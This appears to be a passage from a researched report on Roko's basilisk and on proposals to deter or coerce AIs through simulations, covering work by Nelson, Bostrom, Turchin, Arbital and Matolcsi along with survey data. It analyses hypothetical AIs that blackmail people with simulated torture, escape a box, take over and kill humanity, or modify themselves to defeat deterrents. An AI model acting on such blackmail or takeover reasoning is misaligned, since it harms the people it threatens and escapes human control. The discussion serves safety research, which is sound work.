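It also argued that people had got Roko's conclusion backwards. He had opposed building such an AI, but retellings concluded that everybody should help to build it. RationalWiki described the basilisk as an argument people used to solicit donations, and other outlets repeated this, but the post said that nobody had ever cited an example. The claim matters because it accuses people of using a bad argument to extort money, which is much more serious than writing one.

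### What Yudkowsky believed

Many people took the deletion as evidence that Yudkowsky thought the argument was sound. But he might have deleted it because he feared that some variant of it was dangerous, or because he thought that publishing it could do no good. His statements support these two explanations and not the first:

| Claim | Yudkowsky in July 2010 | Yudkowsky in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Roko's argument is sound | Denied that a Friendly AI would use torture or blackmail, and hoped the rest was false too | Said that this had never occurred to him |
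| Some variant might be dangerous | Said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an increased motive for blackmail | Said that he had feared an unknown variant |
| Publishing it had no benefit | Accused Roko of wanting to sound intelligent | Made this his main reason for the deletion |

In 2010 Yudkowsky mostly wrote about the danger of Roko's post, and remarked that you have to be "really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought". A reader could easily conclude that he thought Roko had come up with one. In 2014 he wrote on Reddit that he had deleted the post as a precaution, without having decided that it was probably a real hazard. He said he had shouted because he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly posted it online. He admitted that shouting was foolish, and that he should have made it clear he didn't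 think Roko was right.

These accounts are compatible. Even in 2010, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew enough about a future superintelligence for the blackmail to work. In December 2010, Roko's former roommate wrote that Yudkowsky already had views on a more general issue that wasn't about failed attempts at Friendly AI. This supports Yudkowsky's later claim that he had been thinking about a class of scenarios and had ignored the details of Roko's. But someone who reads only the 2014 account would underestimate how alarmed he sounded at first. The psychological damage, which he had called a sufficient reason for the shutdown, is also much less prominent in the later account.

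### Whether the deletion was a mistake

Yudkowsky defended the deletion as the obvious way to handle a potential information hazard (a risk of harm from spreading true information). He said it didn't matter how likely the basilisk was to be true, because nobody could gain anything from reading about it. He compared publishing it to what the villains do in David Langford's fiction, where they paint mind-destroying images on walls in the hope that somebody will look.

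A simple model (original to this report) shows what this argument needs. Suppose that *N* people will read a post if a moderator leaves it up and *M* people will read it if he deletes it. Each reader suffers an expected harm *h* and gets an expected benefit *b*, and the deletion costs the forum *C* in lost trust and discussion. Deleting the post is better if

(*N* − *M*) × (*h* − *b*) > *C*.

If reading the post has no benefit, as Yudkowsky thought, then even a very small chance of harm is a reason to keep people from reading it. But deleting the post helps only if fewer people read it as a result. If deletion attracts more readers, it does more harm the more dangerous the post is.

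Nobody knows how many people would have read Roko's post if Yudkowsky had ignored it. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* covers a survey of 3,083 people that ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016. Of those who answered the question, 1,521 (73%) knew what the basilisk was. When asked where they had read the argument, 323 people named Roko's post and 314 named RationalWiki. The original post disappeared quickly, so many of the 323 had probably read a copy.

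Moderators can still sometimes suppress information. A commenter in 2015 pointed out that people hear about censorship only when it fails. He said, for example, that a bot had removed posts about Tesla from Reddit's technology forum for over a year before anyone noticed. A quiet deletion might have worked for Roko's post as well. The 2015 correction criticized Yudkowsky on similar grounds. If he thought someone might repair the argument, he shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public, and if he didn't, a long ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

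The assumption that the benefit *b* is zero is also open to dispute. Roko meant to warn people about CEV, and a critic of the ban thought that hiding a possible flaw in an AI's design made it slightly more likely that somebody would overlook it. If the flaw was real, the benefit of the warning could have been large. But a private message to the people working on CEV would have provided most of that benefit without exposing anyone else to the idea.

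Another commenter asked how much psychological harm justified banning a topic, since many religious people would find LessWrong's ordinary discussions deeply disturbing. Under Yudkowsky's argument, those discussions could still be allowed because they may benefit their readers. But a moderator would then have to judge a topic's benefits, and couldn't justify a ban just by showing that somebody was upset.

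### How many people believed it or worried about it

Claims about the distress grew as people repeated them. Roko mentioned one person with nightmares, and Yudkowsky wrote of psychological damage to "at least some readers". A Slate passage reproduced by West Coast Stat Views goes further than either comment. It reports that Yudkowsky said Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown".

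Gwern Branwen, a longtime LessWrong user, reported that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so confident about whom it affected when they didn't know any such people. The 2016 survey provides some numbers:

| Answer | Respondents | Share of answers to that question |
|---|---|---|
| Roko's argument is correct | 75 | 5.1% |
| It is correct, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
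| It is not correct | 1,055 | 71.8% |
| I have felt anxiety about it | 142 | 8.8% |
| I have, but only because I worry about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| I am worrying about it now | 29 | 1.8% |
| I am, but only because I worry about everything | 60 | 3.7% |

Even the 5.1% may be too high. A few percent of people will agree with almost anything on a survey, and eight of the 75 had said earlier that they didn't know what the basilisk was. Only about half of the 75 thought arguments like Roko's were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, so about 36 people seem to have believed in something like the original threat. The 339 are harder to interpret, since they may have accepted Roko's logic while rejecting one of his premises.

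About 88% of the survey respondents who had worried about the basilisk never did so for more than an hour. The figure of 93.8% in the survey's analysis includes people who hadn't worried at all. Ninety-three people had worried for a day or more, 13 of them for at least a month, so the reports that a few people were badly affected are believable. Anxiety about the basilisk was more common among autistic respondents, but it was much more strongly associated with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, which counts against the remark about autism in Slate.

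The survey took place almost six years after the post, and people who found the subject too upsetting may have left the forum or skipped the questions, so it can't show how many were frightened in July 2010. But its results make it very unlikely that LessWrong's members generally believed the argument.

The survey also bears on the accusation that MIRI (formerly SIAI) profited from the basilisk. People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely to donate to MIRI, but they gave $6,601 in total, about 5% of all reported donations, which was roughly in proportion to their numbers. People who worry about AI in general may be more likely both to donate and to worry about the basilisk.

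Some evidence supports the critics who thought the affair would damage the field. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports that 253 people (16.7%) said thought experiments like the basilisk were dangerous because they made everybody involved look foolish, the most popular answer after "no". One respondent complained that ridicule of the basilisk had stopped most people from considering more plausible ideas about acausal trade.

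### The basilisk as religion

Singler's paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* appeared in 2017 in the journal *Implicit Religion*, whose name refers to religious patterns in activities that people think of as secular. She examines how Roko's argument resembles theological arguments and leaves aside whether it works. She is interested in what the resemblance reveals about how communities like LessWrong draw a moral boundary between themselves and religion. Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence*, whose title alludes to a famous sermon about hell, quotes her calling the basilisk story "an example of implicit religion".

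In later work, Singler suggested that AI makes people anxious because they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. She adapted this from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who explained ideas of dirt and taboo in terms of "matter out of place". The basilisk is an extreme case, since the mind doesn't exist yet but already seems to make demands.

Some LessWrong members noticed the basilisk's resemblance to religion, saying that they had first heard the idea in Sunday school. But a resemblance to hell doesn't show that anybody had faith in the basilisk, and the resemblance is stronger in the retellings than in Roko's post. In Singler's summary, the AI is inevitable and punishes people after death by simulating them, whereas Roko described a threat to living donors from an AI that he hoped nobody would build.

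The religious comparison was still in use in July 2026, when West Coast Stat Views described the basilisk as a vengeful God casting people into hell and called those it had frightened "True Believers". The post quotes Carl Brown, of Internet of Bugs, who calls the belief "unhinged" and points out that it came from the website of a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky). Brown acknowledges that the basilisk has many versions and that some people worried about AI say they believe none of them. He argues that the story is still harmful because it leaves the public with the impression of an impossibly powerful AI, even when someone tells them not to take the torture seriously. Nobody appears to have tested whether it has that effect.

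## Simulations aimed at an AI's own beliefs

Dave had to wonder whether he was simulated because an AI claimed it would copy him. An AI is a computer program, which should make it much easier to copy than a person, so people might be able to use the same uncertainty to restrain an AI. Rolf Nelson proposed this in 2007, more than two years before Armstrong published his story.

### Nelson's promise to a rogue AI

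Nelson posted the idea to the SL4 mailing list and later developed it on his blog. In his example, people accidentally release a rogue AI in 2040. Its only goal is to carry out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect.

Nelson suggested making a loud, public promise many years beforehand. If people build a Friendly AI in 2040 instead of a rogue one, then in about 2050 he will ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. He will run the copy until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it tries to, he will shut it down before it finishes calculating C. If it reforms and finds a harmless way to calculate C, he will let it finish.

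The real rogue AI will know about the promise because it has read the whole internet. It can't tell whether it is the real one in 2040 or the copy in 2050, so it may spare humanity in case it is the copy. Nelson thought the probability of success was low but not zero.

He also realized that a superintelligent AI could probably think of a better promise than he could. His "Open Promise" of November 2007 therefore commits people to ask a later AI which promise would have helped most, and to keep that one. Keeping the promise must use no more than about 0.001% of their resources, and the promise must be worth making, for example by cutting the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to below 49.9995%. Nobody would have to do anything they considered blatantly unethical, such as hurting simulated beings.

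### Why a 0.1% chance might be enough

In *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007), Nelson worked out how seriously the rogue AI would have to take the possibility that it was the copy. His example uses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers the computer programs that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones.

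Alice and Bob both offer to build a Friendly AI. Alice would succeed and Bob would build AIXI by mistake, but nobody else knows which of them is the competent one, so they toss a coin for the job. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her Friendly AI will run AIXI in a simulation and feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won. It will cut off AIXI's reward unless AIXI treats people well. AIXI then observes the same things whoever wins:

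| | Bob won, and AIXI is in the real world | Alice won, and AIXI is in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI takes over and ignores people's interests | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI takes over but gives people reasonable freedom | 0.999 | 0.999 |

If *p* is AIXI's credence that Alice won, ignoring people is worth 1 − *p* on average, and AIXI does better by treating them well if *p* is above 0.001. This holds if the program for the hypothesis that Alice won is at most about 10 bits longer than the program for the hypothesis that Bob won, since each extra bit halves the probability and 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. The two hypotheses differ very little. In one, AIXI is perhaps the first powerful AI, and in the other it is the second.

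The threshold is so low because AIXI gives up almost nothing by sparing people. That also lets Nelson do without Elga's indifference principle, which wouldn't apply here. The principle compares people within a single possible world, while Bob's AIXI and Alice's exist in alternative outcomes of the coin toss, only one of which happens.

### How the deterrent could fail

Nelson listed six ways the plan could go wrong in *Things that could go wrong* (2007):

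1. The AI destroys the world before it gets around to considering that it might be in a simulation.
2. It reasons in some faulty way that makes it reject the idea.
3. Its builders are sure that their own world is real, so they program the AI to assume that it isn't in a simulation.
4. It came about through an evolutionary process, in which acting as though the world was real proved so useful that it became a fixed assumption.
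5. It follows something like EDT and creates a large number of simulated copies of itself.
6. Its goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or include a rule against letting anyone manipulate it through rewards or punishments.

He thought the AI was irrational in the first four cases, because AIs in its position would on average achieve more of their goals if they took the possibility seriously.

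In the fifth case, an AI that takes over the real world could simulate many copies of itself, give them the same early experiences as its own, and then give them whatever they want. If it plans to do this, it can reason that it is probably one of the happy copies rather than the one Alice is testing. Suppose Alice would run one AIXI, while Bob's AIXI would make *N* happy copies of itself. A thirder, who counts every instance in both outcomes, would put the chance of being Alice's AIXI at 1/(*N* + 2). This falls below 0.001 when *N* exceeds 998, so about a thousand copies would defeat the deterrent. Dr. Evil could have protected himself with brains in vats in much the same way.

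In an older draft, Nelson had noticed a problem with such a plan. Partway through, the AI finds out that it is not one of the happy copies and loses interest in looking after them. If the AI foresees this, it never starts the plan. It might solve the problem by sealing the copies in a pod deep underground, where it would be less tempted to take their hardware. Nelson later withdrew the draft because AIXI doesn't really work like that, but other AIs might, like a blackmailer, have trouble following through.

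Readers added further objections. Michael Vassar suggested that the AI might know of another kind of simulation that it was more likely to be in, or that people might be unable to commit to running the copy after they had won. Gwern Branwen pointed out that the AI could use more and more computing power to see whether its world ran out of it.

On LessWrong, a commenter argued that a rogue AI could defeat Nelson's threat by modifying itself, before it looked at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would find it already committed. Another commenter worked out when this would help the AI. Let *B* be the AI's chance of success if it destroys humanity, *G* its chance if it doesn't, and *n* its credence that it is in the real world. If the simulator punishes hostile copies whether or not they can understand the threat, the AI gains by modifying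 itself only if *B* × *n* > *G*. With Nelson's figures of 1 for *B* and 0.999 for *G*, *n* has to be above 99.9%, which is the original threshold. The modification helps only against a simulator who gives up on AIs that can't respond, like the Baron who threatens only people who would pay.

Someone else answered any such threat with "Bring on the torture!" She said her simulated selves would share her goals and would gladly suffer so that she could win in the real world. But the goal of Nelson's rogue AI is to have C calculated, and a simulated AI's calculation of C is as real as any other. A paperclip maximizer might be harder to deter, because it may not count simulated paperclips.

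*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) updated Nelson's list and grouped the failures under three headings. First, the simulation might never happen, because it takes too many resources, the AI might escape from it, or later ethical rules forbid creating such minds. Second, the AI might ignore the deterrent even if the simulations are possible. Nelson acknowledged that the limited version of AIXI in his model can't cope with a world that contains computers as powerful as itself, and most good outcomes would include such computers. He also remarked that people never change their behavior in response to simulation arguments, and that other powerful minds might not either. In 2007 he had guessed that even Elga, in Dr. Evil's position, would honestly say that he wouldn't surrender.

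The third heading covered the possibility that today's promises might make no difference. People might forget them, or keep them in some trivial and convenient way. A Friendly AI might also run the simulations anyway, even against its makers' wishes, because its decision theory recommended it. Most of the new entries are about whether anyone would run the simulations at all, while the 2007 list concentrated on the AI's psychology.

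### Rewarded copies of Dave

Nelson's method can also help someone an AI is threatening. One commenter wanted Dave to promise future copies of himself a party and a blissful existence if they refused the AI's demand, and called these copies "defensive simulations".

Suppose that the boxed AI makes 3 million threatened copies, and that Dave later makes 3 billion rewarded ones with the same experiences up to the choice. If both sets exist, the indifference principle gives him a chance of

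3,000,000 / 3,003,000,001

of being a threatened copy, or about 0.1%. He is about 99.9% likely to be a rewarded one. If a year of bliss makes up for a year of torture, each rewarded copy needs only slightly more than one year of bliss to outweigh the thousand years of torture that each threatened copy faces.

But Dave can't be sure that he will ever build the AI that is supposed to create the rewarded copies. Suppose he is certain about the threatened copies but not about the rewarded ones. His chance of being a threatened copy then depends on whether he is a halfer or a thirder:

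| Credence that the rewarded copies exist | Chance of being a threatened copy, for a halfer | The same, for a thirder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 99.99% | 91% |

A halfer gets little protection unless he is already confident that he will succeed. A thirder gets a lot, but only because he lets large numbers of hypothetical people outweigh his doubts, which also makes him easy to threaten.

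Whether the rewarded copies exist also depends on Dave's choice. If he releases the boxed AI, he will probably never build his own. So if he expects to give in, he should think that the only copies are the threatened ones, which gives him a strong reason to give in. If he expects to refuse, he can expect the party. Another commenter objected that somebody still has to release at least one AI into the galaxy.

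The method turns the dispute into a contest of computing power, which is Elga's "brain race" again. A computer the size of a large box can't match one the size of a galaxy, but the boxed AI can promise to punish billions of copies if it ever escapes some other way. The advantage then goes to whichever side seems likely to control the most computers in the future, which has nothing to do with whether Dave should open the box.

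Turchin's *Back to the Future* mentions the boxed AI's threat as a known use of the same uncertainty, then applies the idea to people who are already suffering. For each moment of someone's agony, a benevolent AI creates 1,000 copies of the next moment in which the pain stops. The sufferer should then expect relief with a probability of about 99.9%. Turchin accepts that benevolent AIs would have to outnumber evil ones by orders of magnitude and would need enormous amounts of computation spread across many universes.

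The proposal assumes that a copy of you is you, even with no causal connection between the two. Without that assumption, the benevolent AI has made a thousand happy people while the original is still in pain. Even if the assumption is true, the evil AI's victim still experiences every moment of torture he would have had anyway. Someone who compares the total harm under each policy, as the impartial Dave did, would count the happy copies as an additional good but wouldn't conclude that anyone had been rescued.

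### Anthropic capture and hostages

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term *anthropic capture* for cases where an AI is influenced by the thought that it may be in a simulation. In Bostrom's version, the AI may cooperate even if it could in fact take over the world, if it expects most simulators to reward cooperation and limited resources are enough to satisfy it. This can happen without anyone promising the AI a reward, and even if no such simulations exist.

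Bostrom also considered that a superintelligent AI might blackmail others by threatening to mistreat conscious simulations, or create simulations to make outsiders unsure whether they were simulated themselves. The boxed AI's messages rely on the same two motives, concern for the copies and fear of being one. Simulations used as hostages must be able to suffer, but a simulator can influence a captured AI that can't suffer, as long as the AI has a goal that the simulator can help or hinder.

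In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) tries to bring about this kind of capture with a text for AIs to read. He thought a rogue AI might doubt that Nelson would ever have a Friendly AI, or that a Friendly AI could model it, so he combined Nelson's argument with around 40 others. One is that the AI may be inside several layers of simulation, each testing its benevolence. He asks the AI to spend about a millionth of its resources on looking after humanity. He guesses that publishing the text raises humanity's chances of survival by about 1%, but he worries that other people could also use plain text to make an AI do what they want.

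### A distant superintelligence

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* argues that the same influence could make a well-meant AI dangerous. Arbital was a site for explaining mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of getting AIs to do what their makers intend). Yudkowsky and others last updated the page in March 2016.

The argument starts with an AI whose goal refers to whatever causes its observations. For example, its builders might tell it to find out who is typing its instructions and do what those people really want. The rest goes as follows:

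1. Somewhere far away, another superintelligent AI wants to control what happens in our part of the universe.
2. It simulates a large number of AIs that our AI can't distinguish from itself.
3. Our AI works out that this is happening, and concludes that it is probably one of the simulated AIs.
4. In a simulation, the simulator decides what causes the keystrokes. Our AI therefore comes to believe that its "programmers" are whatever the simulator has made them.
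5. It acts on this belief. The simulated AIs do the same, but ours is in the real world, where its actions affect us.

The distant AI never contacts ours. The harm comes from our AI's own model of it, so the distant AI needs a reason to act as though it could influence that model. Yudkowsky answered that it may follow a decision theory like TDT or UDT, as Bob had to in order to influence Alice's prediction of him. Running the simulations might take very few resources compared with the part of the universe it would gain. It would prefer to have our AI believe in the simulations without having to run them, which is the advantage of bluffing that Yudkowsky had pointed out in Roko's case.

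The coercion works only if our AI reasons about the causes of its observations in this general way, expects distant AIs to have both the motive and the right decision theory, and has goals that change with its beliefs about its surroundings. Yudkowsky recommended stopping most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences. He also wanted important safeguards to depend on something the AI directly senses, such as a switch that its real programmers can press, because a distant AI can't press it.

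The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom the page credits with noticing the problem, disagreed with the first recommendation. In the comments on Arbital, he called it "pretty futile" to try to stop sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that people can imagine. He was much more optimistic about simpler remedies. He argued that if an AI makes only a few mistakes because it thinks it is simulated, people can correct them, as long as a few mistakes cannot do great damage. An AI that was 99.999% sure it was simulated might make tens of thousands of mistakes, but he regarded this as a failure to learn, because the AI ought to notice the pattern after wrongly predicting a hundred times that it is in a simulation.

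A rough calculation supports his figure. If the AI expects a simulator to interfere visibly with 10% of its observations, each observation without interference multiplies the odds of being in a simulation by 0.9. Odds that start at 99,999 to 1 would fall below 1 to 1 after 110 such observations. But if the simulator waits for the one decision it cares about, the AI's earlier observations don't change the odds.

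The reply to Christiano on the page was that the belief may be correct. If the distant AI really runs a million copies, each of them is right to think it is simulated, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs won't help. Christiano doubted that it made sense to call such beliefs true or false. He objected to giving every indistinguishable observer equal weight, as Elga's principle requires. Dogramaci and colleagues' bias against believing that one is deceived would also change the weights, but a distant AI could make up for any fixed bias by running more copies.

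### How the threats differ

| | Boxed AI | Roko's AI | Nelson's promise | Distant superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is under pressure? | Dave | Donors | A rogue AI | An AI that people have built |
| Does anyone have to feel pain? | Yes | Some punishment has to hurt the donor | No | No |
| Does the victim need a message? | Yes | No | A published promise, though other simulators might have the same effect without one | No |
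| Does a policy of refusing help? | Yes, if the AI predicts it | Yes, if the AI knows who would refuse | Yes, and this would defeat Nelson's plan | Only if the AI's goals don't depend on who is simulating it |

Someone who believes that simulated people can't feel anything has a good reply to Armstrong's AI, but not to Nelson or Yudkowsky. Their arguments depend only on a program behaving the same way in two places because it gets the same inputs in both. This is a much safer assumption about an AI than about a human like Dave.

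A policy of refusing is harder to apply in the last column because the distant AI doesn't need to demand anything. Suppose our AI cares about what happens to people on Earth, whatever it believes about itself, and chooses one policy for all its instances. It can then act as though it were the real one, like the impartial Dave, whose credence made no difference to his choice. But if its goal is to obey whoever causes its keystrokes, its new belief changes whom it is trying to please, and it has no reason to resist.

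Nelson's 2012 list includes an AI that treats his deterrent as "coercion" and ignores it or retaliates. Whether the deterrent is coercion depends on the baseline. Without the simulation, the copy would never have calculated C, so shutting it down leaves it no worse off than if it had never been simulated, and letting it finish is a favor. An AI that takes its control of the Earth as the baseline will see a threat. The Scottish chieftain's offer to the farmer could also be seen as either a favor or a threat, depending on the baseline.

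### Ten planets for sparing the Earth

A more recent proposal removes the punishment. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests that if humanity builds an AI with the right goals and colonizes much of the universe, it should simulate many civilizations on the verge of building AI. Whenever a hostile AI takes over one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does. If the AI modifies itself never to harm the people there, and does so before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation, the simulators give it ten real planets. Otherwise they stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

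Sparing the Earth costs a paperclip maximizer one planet if it is in the real world and gains it ten if it isn't. If *p* is its credence that it is in such a simulation, it should spare the Earth if

10 × *p* > 1 − *p*,

which is true when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Nelson's AIXI needed only 0.1%, but a paperclip maximizer wants every planet it can get and has more to lose. Paying it in real planets also avoids the objection that it wouldn't care about simulated paperclips.

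Matolcsi insists that the offer isn't a threat. He opposes threatening AIs with torture, partly because they might be able to suffer and a clever AI might refuse. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's rule of ignoring blackmail and accepting positive-sum trades could take the offer. A LessWrong commenter had earlier described Nelson's deterrent as a trade too, modeled on counterfactual mugging, in which the rogue AI gives up a little in the world where it wins because a Friendly AI would have given it something in the world where it lost. Roko's post had discussed similar trades.

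Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper on FDT with Yudkowsky, doubted that humanity could offer enough. If survival in our position would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the surviving branches of reality have only one part in 2⁷⁵ of the total weight. To get one planet from an AI that values planets equally in every branch, the survivors would have to give it about 38 billion trillion planets. Matolcsi thought humanity's chances were much better than that. He added that the relevant odds could be those of 200 years ago, when less of the outcome was fixed.

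Soares also argued that the survivors wouldn't know whether the AI that killed everyone wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answered that they could wait to see which AI arose in each simulation and then reward that one. This seems right about the AI's goals, but in the discussion that followed, an objector asked how the survivors would pick out our civilization from all the others that could plausibly have died. Each additional bit of uncertainty halves what they can offer for each civilization.

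Soares's last doubt was that the survivors might prefer to use their planets for themselves. Matolcsi agreed that the trade is a bad deal for someone who only wants to maximize total happiness, since it gives up several planets to save one. He wanted it because he didn't want his friends and their children to die, and he pledged to pay for some of the simulations himself if he lived to see that future. As of 2026, there appears to be no agreement on whether an AI would accept such an offer.

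### What later writers took from 2010

The documented chain of influence mostly excludes the two famous cases. Nelson wrote before either of them appeared, and found Elga's paper only after publishing his own proposal. A commenter on Armstrong's story brought up Nelson's deterrent when suggesting that the boxed AI could carry out its torture after escaping, so at least one reader saw the connection at the time, but this doesn't show that Armstrong got the idea from Nelson.

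Arbital credits Christiano, cites Nelson's "less general suggestion" as a precedent, and doesn't mention Armstrong or Roko as a source. Christiano said that many people, "presumably" including Roko, had understood the problem before he wrote about it, but he was guessing about Roko. Matolcsi traces his own idea to Nelson and mentions Bostrom's anthropic capture as a later appearance of it, which leaves open whether Bostrom had read Nelson. Turchin is the clearest link to the episodes of 2010, since he discusses Roko's argument and the boxed AI's threat alongside Nelson's proposal, and tries to use all of them for a benevolent purpose.
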